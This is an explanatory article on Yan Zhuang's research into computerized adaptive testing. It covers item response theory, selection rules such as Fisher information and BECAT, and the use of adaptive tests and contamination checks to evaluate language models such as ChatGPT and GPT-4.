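# Yan Zhuang's work on adaptive testing and AI evaluation

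## Career, and how an adaptive test works

Yan Zhuang (庄严) is a computer scientist at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (NUAA) in China. Zhuang mainly studies computerized adaptive testing (CAT), in which a computer uses the test-taker's answers so far to choose the next question. The early papers, from 2022 on, are about designing such tests for students. In 2023 Zhuang and co-authors gave an adaptive test to ChatGPT, and in a 2025 position paper they argued that AI evaluation should draw on psychometrics, the science of using tests to measure people's abilities, attitudes and other mental traits.

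Researchers usually score an AI model by giving it every question or task in a benchmark and reporting the percentage it gets right. This is expensive when there are thousands of questions, and the percentage counts bad questions as much as good ones. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing benchmarks often contain redundant, low-quality or wrong questions, as well as contaminated ones, meaning that the questions or their answers were in the model's training data. It cites two results by other groups to show how much shorter a test could be. Polo and co-workers accurately estimated language models' performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions, from 100 of them. Kipnis and co-workers cut six common benchmarks to under 3% of their size and still recovered the performance of more than 5,000 models. Both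 groups gave every model the same short test, so the savings came from the statistics behind adaptive testing rather than from adapting the test to each model.

### Education and posts

Zhuang's homepage, last updated in May 2026, lists Zhuang as an associate professor in NUAA's College of Artificial Intelligence, with a doctorate from the State Key Laboratory of Cognitive Intelligence at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC). Zhuang studied as an undergraduate at "WHUT", presumably Wuhan University of Technology, and ranked first of 243 students by grades. Zhuang won China's National Scholarship as an undergraduate, a master's student and a doctoral student.

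Zhuang's doctoral supervisor was Qi Liu, a professor at the laboratory. The USTC AGI Research Group lists Liu's interests as data mining, machine learning, social network analysis and recommender systems. A recommender system uses a user's earlier responses to choose what to show next, and an adaptive test chooses questions in much the same way. One of Zhuang's 2022 papers, whose title includes the phrase "educational question retrieval", appeared at SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval.

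Liu co-wrote at least 20 of the 26 papers on the homepage. Two other USTC researchers, Zhenya Huang and Enhong Chen, co-wrote at least 17 and at least 12, respectively. Huang is an associate professor whose staff page at the University of Science and Technology of China (2022) lists an early joint paper on adaptive testing, presented at the AAAI conference in February 2022.

The laboratory has close ties to iFLYTEK, a speech-recognition and language-technology company that began as a USTC spin-off and also sells education products. Tang (2017), in *China Unveils First National Key Laboratory for Cognitive Intelligence*, reported that iFLYTEK helped establish the laboratory, that the president of the company's research institute became its director, and that the company's founder headed its first administrative committee. An iFLYTEK vice president said in a company statement that the company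 relies on the laboratory as it develops its Spark language model (iFLYTEK, 2025). The laboratory (认知智能全国重点实验室, 2026) also invited grant proposals on the theory and tools of AI-based assessment, and required applicants to combine the research with iFLYTEK's education products. Shijin Wang of iFLYTEK co-authored at least eight of the papers on Zhuang's homepage, including the 2025 position paper. iFLYTEK has thus been close to this research throughout and has a commercial interest in automated assessment, though that alone is no reason to doubt the results.

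The awards Zhuang lists include third place in the NeurIPS 2020 Education Challenge, a machine-learning competition, and runner-up for best paper at CIKM 2023, a conference on information and knowledge management. The CIKM paper, "Search-Efficient Computerized Adaptive Testing", has eight authors, with Yuting Hong first and Zhuang fourth.

In Nanjing, Zhuang belongs to the iBrain Group, led by Daoqiang Zhang, dean of the College of Artificial Intelligence at NUAA (南京航空航天大学). Zhang's staff page there describes a team of 12 working on brain imaging, the early diagnosis of psychiatric illness and models of cognitive function. Although educational testing is some way from most of that work, Zhang is the last author of a 2026 paper by Zhuang on adaptive testing, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Zhuang describes the research as having two directions, one using AI to improve human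 cognition and the other using what is known about human cognition and measurement to improve AI. Work in the first direction has been applied at the Open University of China, a large distance-learning institution.

The computer-science bibliography dblp lists 15 researchers named Yan Zhuang, and this one's publications are under "Yan Zhuang 0001". Others with the same name work on medical imaging, combinatorics and network security.

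### Calibrating the items

An ordinary exam puts the same items to everyone, an item being one question in a test or benchmark. A strong candidate spends much of the time on items that were never in doubt, and a weak one guesses at the hard end of the paper. The examiner learns little from either. An adaptive test aims to skip those stretches. Zhuang and colleagues trace the idea to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905, well before computers, and name the GRE, GMAT and SAT as modern exams that use it. (The present GRE and SAT adapt by whole sections, so a candidate does not get a newly chosen item after every answer.)

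Before anyone takes an adaptive test, its designers need an item bank, which is the stock of questions the computer will draw from, and they need to know the properties of each item. They get these through calibration. An earlier group of test-takers answers the items, and the designers fit a statistical model to the pattern of right and wrong answers. The resulting numbers stay fixed during the test. When the test-taker is a language model, the earlier group consists of other language models. If that group was small or very unlike the later test-taker, the computer will choose items and calculate the score from the wrong numbers, and nothing in the procedure will correct them.

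The statistical model usually comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of models giving the probability of a correct answer from ability and the properties of the item. Ability, written θ, is the unobserved trait that the test tries to estimate. It has no natural zero or unit, so designers commonly set the average of the calibration group to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. In the common three-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

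P(θ) = c + (1 − c) σ[α(θ − β)], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. The other three letters describe the item.

Difficulty, β, sets the curve's position on the ability scale. The higher an item's β, the more ability a test-taker needs for the same chance of success. Zhuang and colleagues describe difficulty as the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly, but this is exact only when c is zero. In general, the chance at θ = β is (1 + c)/2, which is 62.5% for a multiple-choice item with c = 0.25.

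Discrimination, α, sets how steep the curve is, and so how sharply the item separates test-takers of different ability. Suppose an item has c = 0, and one test-taker is a unit above its difficulty and another a unit below. They answer correctly 73% and 27% of the time if α = 1, and 88% and 12% of the time if α = 2. A correct answer is therefore much better evidence that the stronger test-taker gave it when α = 2.

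The guessing factor, c, is the rate at which even very weak test-takers get the item right, and it sets the floor of the curve. On a four-option question, it is often near one in four.

### Estimating ability from the answers so far

Once the test begins, the computer looks for the value of θ that best explains the answers it has. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, it maximizes the log-likelihood

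Σ [y log P(θ) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(θ))],

where the sum runs over the items answered so far. Adding up the terms in this way assumes that, given the test-taker's ability, the answers are independent of one another. Zhuang and colleagues also spell out a second assumption, that ability stays constant throughout the test.

Suppose a test-taker gets an item with β = 0 right and an item with β = 1 wrong, both with α = 1 and c = 0. For such items, the best estimate of ability is the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. Here that number is one, and the estimate is θ = 0.5. The computer then gives a third item of the same kind with β = 0.5. A right answer raises the estimate to about 1.22, and a wrong answer lowers it to about −0.22. Either way, one response shifts the estimate by about 0.72, most of a standard deviation in the calibration group, so early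 estimates are very unreliable.

Maximum-likelihood estimation breaks down at the very start of a test. As long as a test-taker has got everything right, a higher θ always fits the answers better, so the estimate goes to infinity. After a wrong first answer, it goes to negative infinity. Bayesian estimation avoids this by assuming a distribution of abilities beforehand, so the estimate starts in the middle and shifts as answers come in.

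### Choosing the most informative item

The computer now needs a way to rank the remaining items. The classical choice is Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer to an item narrows the estimate of ability:

I(θ) = [P′(θ)]² / (P(θ)(1 − P(θ))).

P′ is the slope of the item's curve, so the numerator is large where a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success. The denominator is the variance, or noise, of a single right-or-wrong answer. The computer calculates I at the current estimate of θ for every unused item and gives the test-taker the item with the highest value.

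When the guessing factor is zero, the slope equals αP(1 − P) and the expression reduces to α²P(1 − P). This is largest at P = 1/2, so the rule of thumb is that the best next item is one the test-taker has an even chance of getting right. The simpler formula is wrong when the guessing factor is above zero. With c = 0.25, α = 1 and β = θ, the full formula gives 0.15, while α²P(1 − P) would give 0.23, an overstatement of more than half. The same item would give 0.25 if lucky guesses were impossible. Guessing also makes the best item slightly easier than one matched to the test-taker's ability, by about 0.3 on the θ scale.

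Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. This follows from a theorem that Zhuang and colleagues give. As the number of answers grows, the distribution of the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches a normal distribution centered on the true ability, with a variance of one over the total information. This is an approximation for a test of ten or twenty items.

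For a test-taker with θ = 0 and items with α = 1 and c = 0, an item with β = 0 is an exact match. The chance of success is 0.5, so the information is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The test-taker succeeds only 12% of the time on a harder item with β = 2, which gives information of about 0.105. An easy item with β = −2 gives the same amount, because a likely success is as uninformative as a likely failure. Twenty matched items give total information of 5 and a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45. Twenty mismatched items give 2.1 and a standard error of 0.69. It would take about 48 mismatched items to reach a standard error of 0.45.

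| Distance between difficulty and ability | Chance of success (harder / easier item) | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of about 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 20 |
| 1 | 27% / 73% | 0.197 | 26 |
| 2 | 12% / 88% | 0.105 | 48 |
| 3 | 5% / 95% | 0.045 | 111 |

The comparison of 20 items with 48 overstates the usual gain, because no sensible designer would write a fixed test made up entirely of mismatched items. A fairer comparison is with a fixed test that has equal numbers of items at β = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. To reach the same precision, that test needs about 30 items for a test-taker at θ = 0 and about 41 for one at θ = 2, so adaptation saves a third of the items in the first case and half in the second. People or models far from the average gain most, as long as the bank holds items at their level. For a test-taker at θ = 4, the hardest items in this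 bank are two units too easy, so no selection rule can get more than 0.105 of information per item.

An item with high discrimination, α, gives a lot of information over a narrow range of abilities and very little outside it. Doubling α to 2 quadruples the information of a perfectly matched item, from 0.25 to 1, so five such items give as much information as twenty with an α of 1. But if the item is two units away from the test-taker's ability, it gives only 0.07, less than an item with an α of 1 at the same distance.

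This matters because the computer has only an estimate of θ. Early in the test that estimate can be badly off, so the item with the most Fisher information may suit someone of a different ability. Zhuang and colleagues describe a remedy by Chang and co-workers, who replaced Fisher information with an index based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Their rule favours items that would distinguish the current estimate from other abilities in a window around it. The window is wide at first, when the estimate is poor, and narrows as answers come in. After t answers it extends 3/√t on either side, which is three units after the first answer, one after the ninth and half a unit after the 36th.

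### Repeating and stopping

After each answer, the computer re-estimates θ, re-ranks the unused items and gives the next one. Always choosing the most informative item would give the same few highly discriminating items to almost everyone, and those items would soon leak. Systems in use therefore limit how often each item may appear, which makes their estimates somewhat less precise.

The loop ends according to a rule the designers set in advance. They may fix the number of items, which makes some test-takers' scores more precise than others', or set a target for the standard error, which makes the test's length vary. In the example above, reaching a target of 0.45 would take about 20 well-matched items, and somewhat more in practice because the first few would be poorly matched to the test-taker.

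The score is the final estimate of θ. The percentage of right answers wouldn't work as a score, because an adaptive test steers both strong and weak test-takers towards items they get right about half the time. Two test-takers who each get ten out of twenty right may have very different abilities if one of them was given much harder items.

Nobody can observe the true θ, so it is hard to check whether such a system works. Zhuang and colleagues describe two approaches. In a simulation, researchers invent test-takers with known abilities, generate their answers from the model, run the test and measure how far the estimates are from the true abilities. This shows how efficiently a selection rule works if the model is right, but it can't test the model itself, because the same equation produces the answers and scores them. In the other approach, researchers use real records. They hold back some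 of a test-taker's answers, estimate ability from the rest and check how well that estimate predicts the answers they held back.

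## Methods for testing students

Fisher information and the Kullback–Leibler index are formulas that statisticians worked out by hand for item response theory (IRT). They don't apply directly to other models of the test-taker, and collecting more student records doesn't improve them. In their survey of adaptive testing, Zhuang and colleagues sort the alternatives into four families. (Liu is first author of the early versions, posted from 2024, and Zhuang of the version the journal IEEE TPAMI accepted in 2026.) Active learning picks the question whose answer should change the estimate most, whatever the model. Reinforcement learning and meta-learning both train a selection rule on past records. Subset selection looks for a few questions whose answers can represent answers to the whole bank. Zhuang began with a trained rule and moved to subset selection in 2023.

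### Learning the rule from past records

*Fully Adaptive Framework* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) builds on *BOBCAT* (Ghosh and Lan, 2021), an earlier system that learned from students' answers which question to ask next. Its system, NCAT, trains by replaying old student records as tests. It splits each student's record at random, making 70% of the questions available for the test and holding back the rest. It picks an available question, looks up the student's answer and re-estimates the student's ability. The better the new estimate predicts the held-back answers, the higher the reward. Rewards add up over the whole test, so a question can be worth asking even if it improves the predictions only later. A neural network learns from these rewards to score every question in the bank, given the answers so far.

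The network also compares right answers with wrong ones. A student who gets a multiplication question right but an easier addition question wrong may have guessed the first answer or made a careless mistake on the second, and the network can learn to allow for both possibilities. Without this comparison, accuracy after 20 questions fell by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points.

The researchers tested NCAT on three sets of mathematics records: ASSIST, from the American tutoring platform ASSISTments; NIPS-EDU, from the learning platform Eedi; and EXAM, from Chinese junior high school students. After ten questions, NCAT predicted held-back answers with 74.8% accuracy on ASSIST and 70.3% on NIPS-EDU. The Fisher information method needed 20 questions to reach about the same accuracy (74.1% and 70.6%). NCAT saved fewer questions on EXAM.

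A rule that always picks the top-scoring question also leaves much of a large bank unused. If every test starts with the same question, a ten-question test can reach at most 1,023 different questions. NCAT therefore picks partly at random, with less randomness as the test goes on. In a simulation on ASSIST, this cut the average exposure rate of questions from 15.1% to 5.2% and lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

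### Keeping several estimates

A lucky guess can distort the result of an adaptive test more than that of a paper test. Gao, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses*, point out that test-takers can't go back and revise their answers, while the computer keeps using those answers to update its estimate of their ability. A misleading answer therefore affects which questions come next. Zhuang, Liu and six co-authors addressed errors in the estimate in *A Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing Approach in Educational Question Retrieval*, presented at the SIGIR conference in July 2022. Their method keeps several estimates of ability instead of one. The computer finds an estimate that fits the answers so far, then repeatedly searches for another that also fits but lies away from the average of those already found.

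The two-answer example from the previous section shows why this could help. If a student answers a question of difficulty 0 correctly and one of difficulty 1 incorrectly, the best estimate of the student's ability is 0.5. But an ability of 0 or 1 would make those answers 94% as likely as an ability of 0.5 would, and a rule that uses only the best estimate ignores those possibilities.

The survey does not clearly show how much using several estimates improves on Fisher information alone. Zhuang and colleagues list results as AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher predicted probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one (guessing would score 50%). On the Eedi records, Fisher information with several estimates reached 75.99% after 20 questions. Fisher information alone reached 72.66% in one paper and 76.24% in another, so differences in set-up could hide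 or mimic a gain.

### Replacing true ability with a target

A student's true ability, θ₀, cannot be observed, so NCAT rewards good predictions instead. *A Bounded Ability Estimation for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces θ₀ with θ*, the ability the computer would estimate if the student answered every question in the bank. *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) uses a similar reference point, the distribution of likely abilities given the student's answers to the whole bank.

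θ* should be close to a student's true ability because maximum-likelihood estimates approach the true value as answers accumulate, and a bank holds far more questions than a test. The researchers checked this with 100 simulated students and the EXAM bank of 1,650 questions. Beyond about 300 questions, the estimate was very close to the true ability. When they changed 25% of wrong answers to right and 5% of right answers to wrong, the mean squared error stayed below 0.1, a typical error of up to about 0.3.

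A larger question bank would not necessarily remove that remaining error. If the model doesn't allow for guessing, lucky guesses all push the estimate upwards, so the errors don't cancel out. The simulated students also followed IRT exactly. For real students, any flaws in the bank affect θ*, and Zhuang and colleagues say that test designers still have to deal with biased questions.

### Choosing a subset that leads to the same estimate

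The method, BECAT, relies on how the computer estimates θ. The computer starts from some value and adjusts it step by step to reduce the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood. Each answer contributes a gradient that pushes the estimate up or down. With no guessing factor, a right answer pushes θ up by α(1 − P) and a wrong one pushes it down by αP, so surprising answers push harder. The estimate settles where these pushes cancel out.

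If a few answers, suitably weighted, pushed θ just as the whole bank would, they would lead to θ*. BECAT therefore looks for a set S of T questions, with weights γ, that minimizes

max over θ of ‖ Σ_{j∈S} γⱼ∇ℓⱼ(θ) − Σ_{i∈Q} ∇ℓᵢ(θ) ‖,

where Q is the bank and ∇ℓ is the gradient from one answer. The maximum covers the worst case, since the student's ability is unknown. In this form, testing becomes subset selection, much like choosing a small part of a dataset that trains a model as well as the whole.

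There are about 10⁴⁶ ways to choose 20 questions from 1,650, too many for a computer to try, so BECAT solves an easier problem. It matches each question in the bank to the chosen question with the most similar gradient, and tries to make the total similarity as high as possible. A chosen question's weight is the number of bank questions matched to it, so if 90 are matched to it, its answer counts 90 times. BECAT adds questions one at a time, always taking the one that raises the total most. For a fixed objective of this kind, this procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible total.

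Gradients depend on answers the student hasn't given yet, so BECAT averages over right and wrong answers, weighted by their probabilities at the current estimate of θ. The test is adaptive because each new answer changes this estimate, which changes the similarities and so which question comes next. This also changes the objective during the test, so the 63% guarantee doesn't strictly cover the whole sequence of questions.

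Comparing every pair of questions at every possible ability would be slow. BECAT skips comparisons that can't change which question it chooses, and checks only a few plausible abilities, which it finds using the 2022 method of keeping several estimates. These shortcuts make it two to three times faster, about as fast as the Kullback–Leibler index.

### What the error bound guarantees

Zhuang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected squared distance between the estimate and θ*. With μ for the minimum curvature of the loss, it is

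E‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ (2εDμ + σₗ² + 2σ_f DμH) / μ².

ε is the mismatch between the subset's gradient and the bank's, and D is the largest possible distance between an ability and θ*. The two σ terms are upper limits on the gradients of the loss and of the items' curves. H measures how improbable the answers expected at the current estimate would be for someone with ability θ*.

The bound applies at each step, on average over the student's possible answers. It assumes that the loss function curves upwards by at least μ everywhere. IRT meets this condition if the designers add a penalty for extreme abilities, but neural models generally don't. The bound also does not limit the gap between θ* and the student's true ability.

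The bound is also very loose. If the loss has its minimum at θ* and curvature of at least μ, its gradient at the farthest ability must be at least μD. Provided σₗ covers the same range of abilities, the term σₗ²/μ² is then at least D², the largest possible squared error, even with a perfect match (ε = 0). The survey lists strong theoretical guarantees as the main advantage of subset selection, but IRT users would learn little from this theorem about the size of their errors, and the evidence for BECAT comes mainly from its experiments.

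### The experiments, and what they can miss

The 2023 paper uses the same three sources of records as the 2022 one. NIPS-EDU is the largest, with 220,274 students and 27,613 questions. EXAM, supplied by iFLYTEK, has 9,214 students. The table gives the AUC, in percent, when each method selects questions for IRT.

| Method | ASSIST, 5 / 20 questions | NIPS-EDU, 5 / 20 questions | EXAM, 5 / 20 questions |
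|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70.68 / 72.61 | 69.05 / 74.82 | 70.34 / 74.22 |
| Fisher information | 71.33 / 73.54 | 70.60 / 76.24 | 70.57 / 74.89 |
| BOBCAT | 71.68 / 73.39 | 74.42 / 76.58 | 68.17 / 72.88 |
| NCAT | 71.53 / 73.50 | 72.11 / 76.66 | 70.72 / 74.29 |
| BECAT | 71.44 / 73.61 | 73.15 / 76.82 | 70.74 / 75.00 |

BECAT comes first on all three datasets after 20 questions, but its lead over Fisher information is only 0.07 to 0.58 points. After five questions on NIPS-EDU it trails BOBCAT, which can use patterns from earlier students when there is little data on the current one. NCAT does less well here than in its own paper, where it beat Fisher information by 1.9 points after 20 questions on EXAM. Here it is 0.6 points behind.

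BECAT had a clearer advantage in the simulation, which used students of known ability and the EXAM bank. It reached the same error with 15% fewer questions on average, and with up to 20% fewer than Fisher information.

Predicting held-out answers is an insensitive test of a selection rule. An error of 0.3 in θ changes a 50% chance of success to 57%, which often won't alter a right-or-wrong prediction. The computer can also choose only from questions the student has answered. Students in EXAM answered 14.5 questions on average, so for many of them a 20-question test would include every available question, whichever rule was used. Methods that score similarly in the table could therefore still differ in how well they estimate ability.

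In a simulation, the computer can choose any question in the bank, but the simulation generates answers from the same item properties that the computer uses for scoring. Real calibration has errors, and a rule that favours high discrimination, as BECAT does, will tend to pick questions whose discrimination was overestimated. The simulated saving of 15% may therefore be smaller in real tests.

Neither check measures whether the estimates rank students in the right order, which matters most when a test is used to decide admissions. Two students with abilities of 0.9 and 1.0 could get estimates of 1.0 and 0.9, so small errors can reverse their ranking. *Computerized Adaptive Testing via Collaborative Ranking* (2024), which Zhuang co-wrote, reports that BECAT may rank students no better than random selection does.

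### The 2025 and 2026 papers

In *A Closed-Form Solution for Fast and Reliable Adaptive Testing*, Zhuang, Ke and colleagues (2025) return to the computation needed to choose a subset of questions. Judging a subset requires calculating the estimate it would lead to, which puts one optimization problem inside another. Earlier methods needed either extra computation to approximate the answer or a lot of training data. The new method uses an explicit formula that reduces the bias in the gradient while keeping the Hessian, or curvature, stable. The computer can then add questions one by one, as in BECAT.

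Under a standard approximation, the error in a subset's estimate is its leftover gradient at the target divided by its curvature there, so both quantities matter. A leftover gradient of 0.5 shifts the estimate by 0.1 if the curvature is 5, but by 0.24 if it is 2.1. In IRT without guessing, that curvature is the Fisher information, so the old measure still has a part in the new method.

On large educational datasets, Zhuang and colleagues needed 10% fewer questions than the best existing methods to reach the same accuracy. They can also calculate how much disturbances in a student's behaviour would shift the estimate of the student's ability.

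The latest paper in this line is "Efficient Adaptive Testing via Gradient Path Matching Subset Selection for AI Education", which Zhuang lists for ICML 2026. The title suggests that the method matches gradients along the path the estimate takes, whereas BECAT guards against the worst case over all abilities. Zachary Pardos of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jinze Wu of iFLYTEK co-wrote both this paper and the BECAT paper.

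### Limits in practice

According to Zhuang and colleagues, the newer methods have not replaced statistical rules in tests in actual use, especially where examiners need to explain the choice of questions or limit computation. Trained rules also take more resources to set up and can pick up biases from old records. Subset selection needs no training, but it performs poorly at the start of a test.

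Overexposed questions are a problem for every family of methods. A common remedy, the Sympson–Hetter method, randomly decides whether to show the student each question the computer selects. This limits how often popular questions appear but may do little to increase the use of those the computer rarely selects.

Some questions in NAPLAN, Australia's national school tests, drew criticism as unfair because they didn't relate to the lives of rural students. Selecting questions by Fisher information can make such a problem worse. If the questions that best separate stronger students from weaker ones depend on knowledge that one group is more likely to have, the selection rule will keep choosing them. Test providers check for questions that work differently across groups, and adjust scores so that students who answered different questions can be compared.

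Choosing a question takes longer as the question bank grows, because most rules score every question before each choice. The makers of the GMAT use rules written by experts to reduce the number of questions considered. The CIKM 2023 paper that Zhuang co-wrote arranges the bank as a tree, so that the number of search steps grows with the logarithm of the bank's size. According to the survey, such retrieval methods can make the search up to 200 times faster, while fairness measures, like limits on how often a question is used, may reduce accuracy somewhat.

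Published results are also hard to compare because their set-ups differ. The group maintains EduCAT, an open-source library that puts the main methods in one code base so that researchers can run them under the same conditions. Zhuang's homepage gives no results from the application at the Open University of China.

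## Experiments on language models

Between 5 and 20 May 2023, Zhuang's group tested six chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, using the kind of adaptive test it had been designing for students. The tests covered computer science, high-school mathematics and programming, and each stopped after at most 20 items. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) described the results that June in a preprint, *Efficiently Measuring the Cognitive Ability of LLMs*.

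### Chatbots on the students' scale

The researchers calibrated the items on 15,866 students in computer science, 107,674 in mathematics and 1,388 in programming. An item's difficulty therefore meant how hard students had found it, and a chatbot's ability, estimated with item response theory (IRT), was on the same scale as the students'. A model's benchmark percentage can be compared with human performance only if people have also taken the benchmark. The table shows average abilities.

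| Subject | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Top 20% of students | Top 50% of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Programming | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Computer science | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

In computer science, GPT-4 was well ahead of the best fifth of students, and ChatGPT equalled them. In mathematics, GPT-4 only matched the average of the top half, and ChatGPT was far behind. Models have since gone far beyond high-school mathematics, so these figures only show what chatbots could do in spring 2023.

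If abilities are roughly normally distributed, the average of the top half is the level of a student who does better than nearly four-fifths of the group, so GPT-4's tie in mathematics was a better result than it may look. The scale cannot be the usual one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, on which the top 20% would average 1.40 and the top half 0.80. Those two averages are 0.6 standard deviations apart on any normal scale. Here they differ by 0.08 or 0.09, so one standard deviation is about 0.13 to 0.15. On that rough conversion, ChatGPT's mathematics was about one and a half standard deviations below the average student's, somewhere in the bottom tenth.

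Twenty well-matched items with a discrimination of 1 leave a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations, or 0.06 on the programming scale by the same conversion. GPT-4 and ChatGPT were only 0.04 apart in programming, so one such test could not reliably show which was better. More discriminating items, or an average over several tests, would reduce the error. The gap of 0.34 in mathematics is much too large to be due to measurement error of this size.

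Calibrating on students also has a drawback. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Position* that models and people often find different things hard. For example, a model may complete a logically complicated task but fail to tell whether 9.12 or 9.9 is larger. If a chatbot fails an item that most students find easy, the computer lowers its estimate and chooses an item that is even easier for students but may be no easier for the chatbot. The final estimate is still on the students' scale, but it predicts the chatbot's other answers less well than it would predict a student's. By 2025 the group was describing calibration on the answers of other models, which should reduce this problem but gives up the direct comparison with people.

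### The "careless student"

The preprint also called ChatGPT a "careless student". The evidence was that the error in its estimated ability followed a similar curve during the test to that of students given 10% guesses and 30% slips. A guess is a right answer to an item the student can't do, and a slip is a wrong answer to an item the student can do.

Such noise does slow the fall in error. With those rates of guessing and slipping, a student who knows the answer to an item half the time gets it right 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40% of the time. Even a student who knew everything would score only 70%. With a discrimination of 1, an answer to a perfectly matched item gives about 0.094 of Fisher information instead of 0.25. After 20 such items the standard error is 0.73, compared with 0.45 for a student who never guessed or slipped.

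But a similar curve is weak evidence of carelessness. Uneven knowledge across topics could also produce it, as could item difficulties that are accurate for students but not for ChatGPT. The curve also can't show which answers were slips. That would require asking ChatGPT the same items repeatedly. A wrong answer could fairly be called a slip if ChatGPT usually got that item right.

In the 2025 paper, ChatGPT answered one item five times, in separate sessions with an identical prompt, and gave four different answers, only one of which was correct. That looks more like not knowing the answer than like a careless slip, though it is a single item. The researchers also asked ChatGPT four-option mathematics questions ten times each and found that its choices depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Some of the apparent carelessness may therefore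 come from a setting the user can change, so the comparison with a student is rather loose.

### Why 20% became 60%

An appendix to the 2025 paper examines again how many items an adaptive test saves. Its experiments use MATH, a public benchmark of mathematics problems for AI models. The 2023 preprint used a different dataset with the same name, which consisted of iFLYTEK's records of high-school students.

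In the first experiment, the researchers estimated the abilities of a group of language models from their answers to the benchmark and treated these estimates as the true values. They then simulated answers from models with those abilities. Choosing items by Fisher information matched the accuracy of random sampling while using at most 20% of the items. The preprint had reported the same figure from a simulation with 100 artificial examinees.

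The second experiment used the real answers of 20 language models. The researchers ranked the models by accuracy on the whole benchmark, then checked how closely rankings based on fewer items matched the full ranking. Adaptive selection needed about 60% of the items to reach its highest agreement.

The gap exists mainly because simulated answers follow the IRT model by construction. A simulated model that fails an item of medium difficulty is less likely to solve a hard one. Real models may be good at algebra and poor at geometry, or fail an easy problem because of its wording, and a single ability score cannot predict this. Each answer is therefore less informative about the remaining items than Fisher information implies.

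The two experiments also measured success differently, by closeness to a true ability in the simulation and by agreement with percentages of right answers in the ranking experiment. Percentages count every item equally, whereas IRT gives more weight to items with high discrimination. Suppose two models answer the same items and guessing plays no part. One gets three items right, each with a discrimination of 0.5, and the other gets two right, each with a discrimination of 1. The first has the higher percentage, but the second has the higher estimated ability, because the discriminations of its right answers add up to 2 rather than 1.5. An adaptive test could therefore estimate ability very well and still disagree with the official ranking. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

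The 60% figure is more relevant to somebody deciding whether to shorten a benchmark, and it would still save two-fifths of the running cost. But it comes from only 20 models on one benchmark, and the results varied noticeably between runs. Part of the benefit also came from the scoring rather than the choice of items. Even with randomly selected items, ranking models by estimated ability agreed better with the full benchmark than ranking them by percentage did.

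The researchers also measured how similar the tests were across models using the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of items two tests share by the number that appear in either. The tests became more alike as they grew longer, and models from the same manufacturer tended to get similar items. Some convergence is inevitable, because two tests that each contain 80% of a benchmark must share at least 60% of it. Tests long enough to produce the best ranking are therefore much less adapted to each model than shorter ones.

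### What leaked items look like

Contamination is a harder problem than cost, because developers of closed models don't disclose their training data. Even a weak model may answer an item correctly if it has seen it before, and in IRT a high success rate among weak test-takers appears as a high guessing factor. Zhuang and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks: MATH, NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and RAFT (text classification). They split each benchmark in half and put the answers, or hints, for one half into the models' prompts. When they calibrated all the items, the leaked ones had significantly higher guessing factors.

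This setting favours the method. A model with the answer in its prompt only has to copy it, while one that met the item in its training data may remember it partly or not at all. The experiment also helped both weak and strong models, but in practice a leak might help only some of them. If those were the strongest, their extra right answers would look like ability, and the guessing factor might hardly change.

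A guessing factor can also be high because an item is easy, even if it hasn't leaked. The appendix lists items from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems where the model must produce a number rather than choose from options. One asks how many thorns there are on three rose bushes with 25 roses each and eight thorns per rose. Its guessing factor is 0.63 because the problem is so easy that weak models solve it, not because they often guess 600 by luck. By contrast, a long problem about trading stickers for buttons has a difficulty of 5.3 and a guessing factor of 0.02. The guessing factor therefore seems better suited to picking out items for a closer look than to proving a leak.

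It could still make an adaptive test more resistant to leaks. Even for a perfectly matched test-taker, the rose-bush item gives only about 0.06 of Fisher information, compared with 0.26 if its guessing factor were zero. A rule that uses the full formula would therefore tend to avoid such items, whether they were leaked or merely easy. This works only if the leak affected the models used for calibration, because a leak that reached only the model now taking the test would not change the item's numbers.

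Two other papers, neither led by Zhuang, test for memorization more directly. *PertEval* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024), on which Zhuang is fourth author, reworded and reformatted multiple-choice questions while keeping the knowledge they tested. GPT-4's score on the MMLU benchmark fell by 25.8 percentage points when it had to answer both the original and altered versions correctly. *Rethinking Pretraining Data Detection for LLMs* (Ke, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) looks for memorized text in how a model's word-by-word probabilities fluctuate over a whole passage, which improved detection by 0.6 to 1.7 AUC points over the best earlier methods.

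### One short benchmark for every model

An adaptive test has to run item by item, and it gives each model a different set of questions. In *Efficient Benchmarking via Bias-Bounded Subset Selection*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead looked for one subset to use for all models, from which they could estimate the percentage a model would have scored on the full benchmark. This is close to the subset selection Zhuang had used for students, except that it estimates the benchmark score rather than the ability that would be estimated from the whole question bank.

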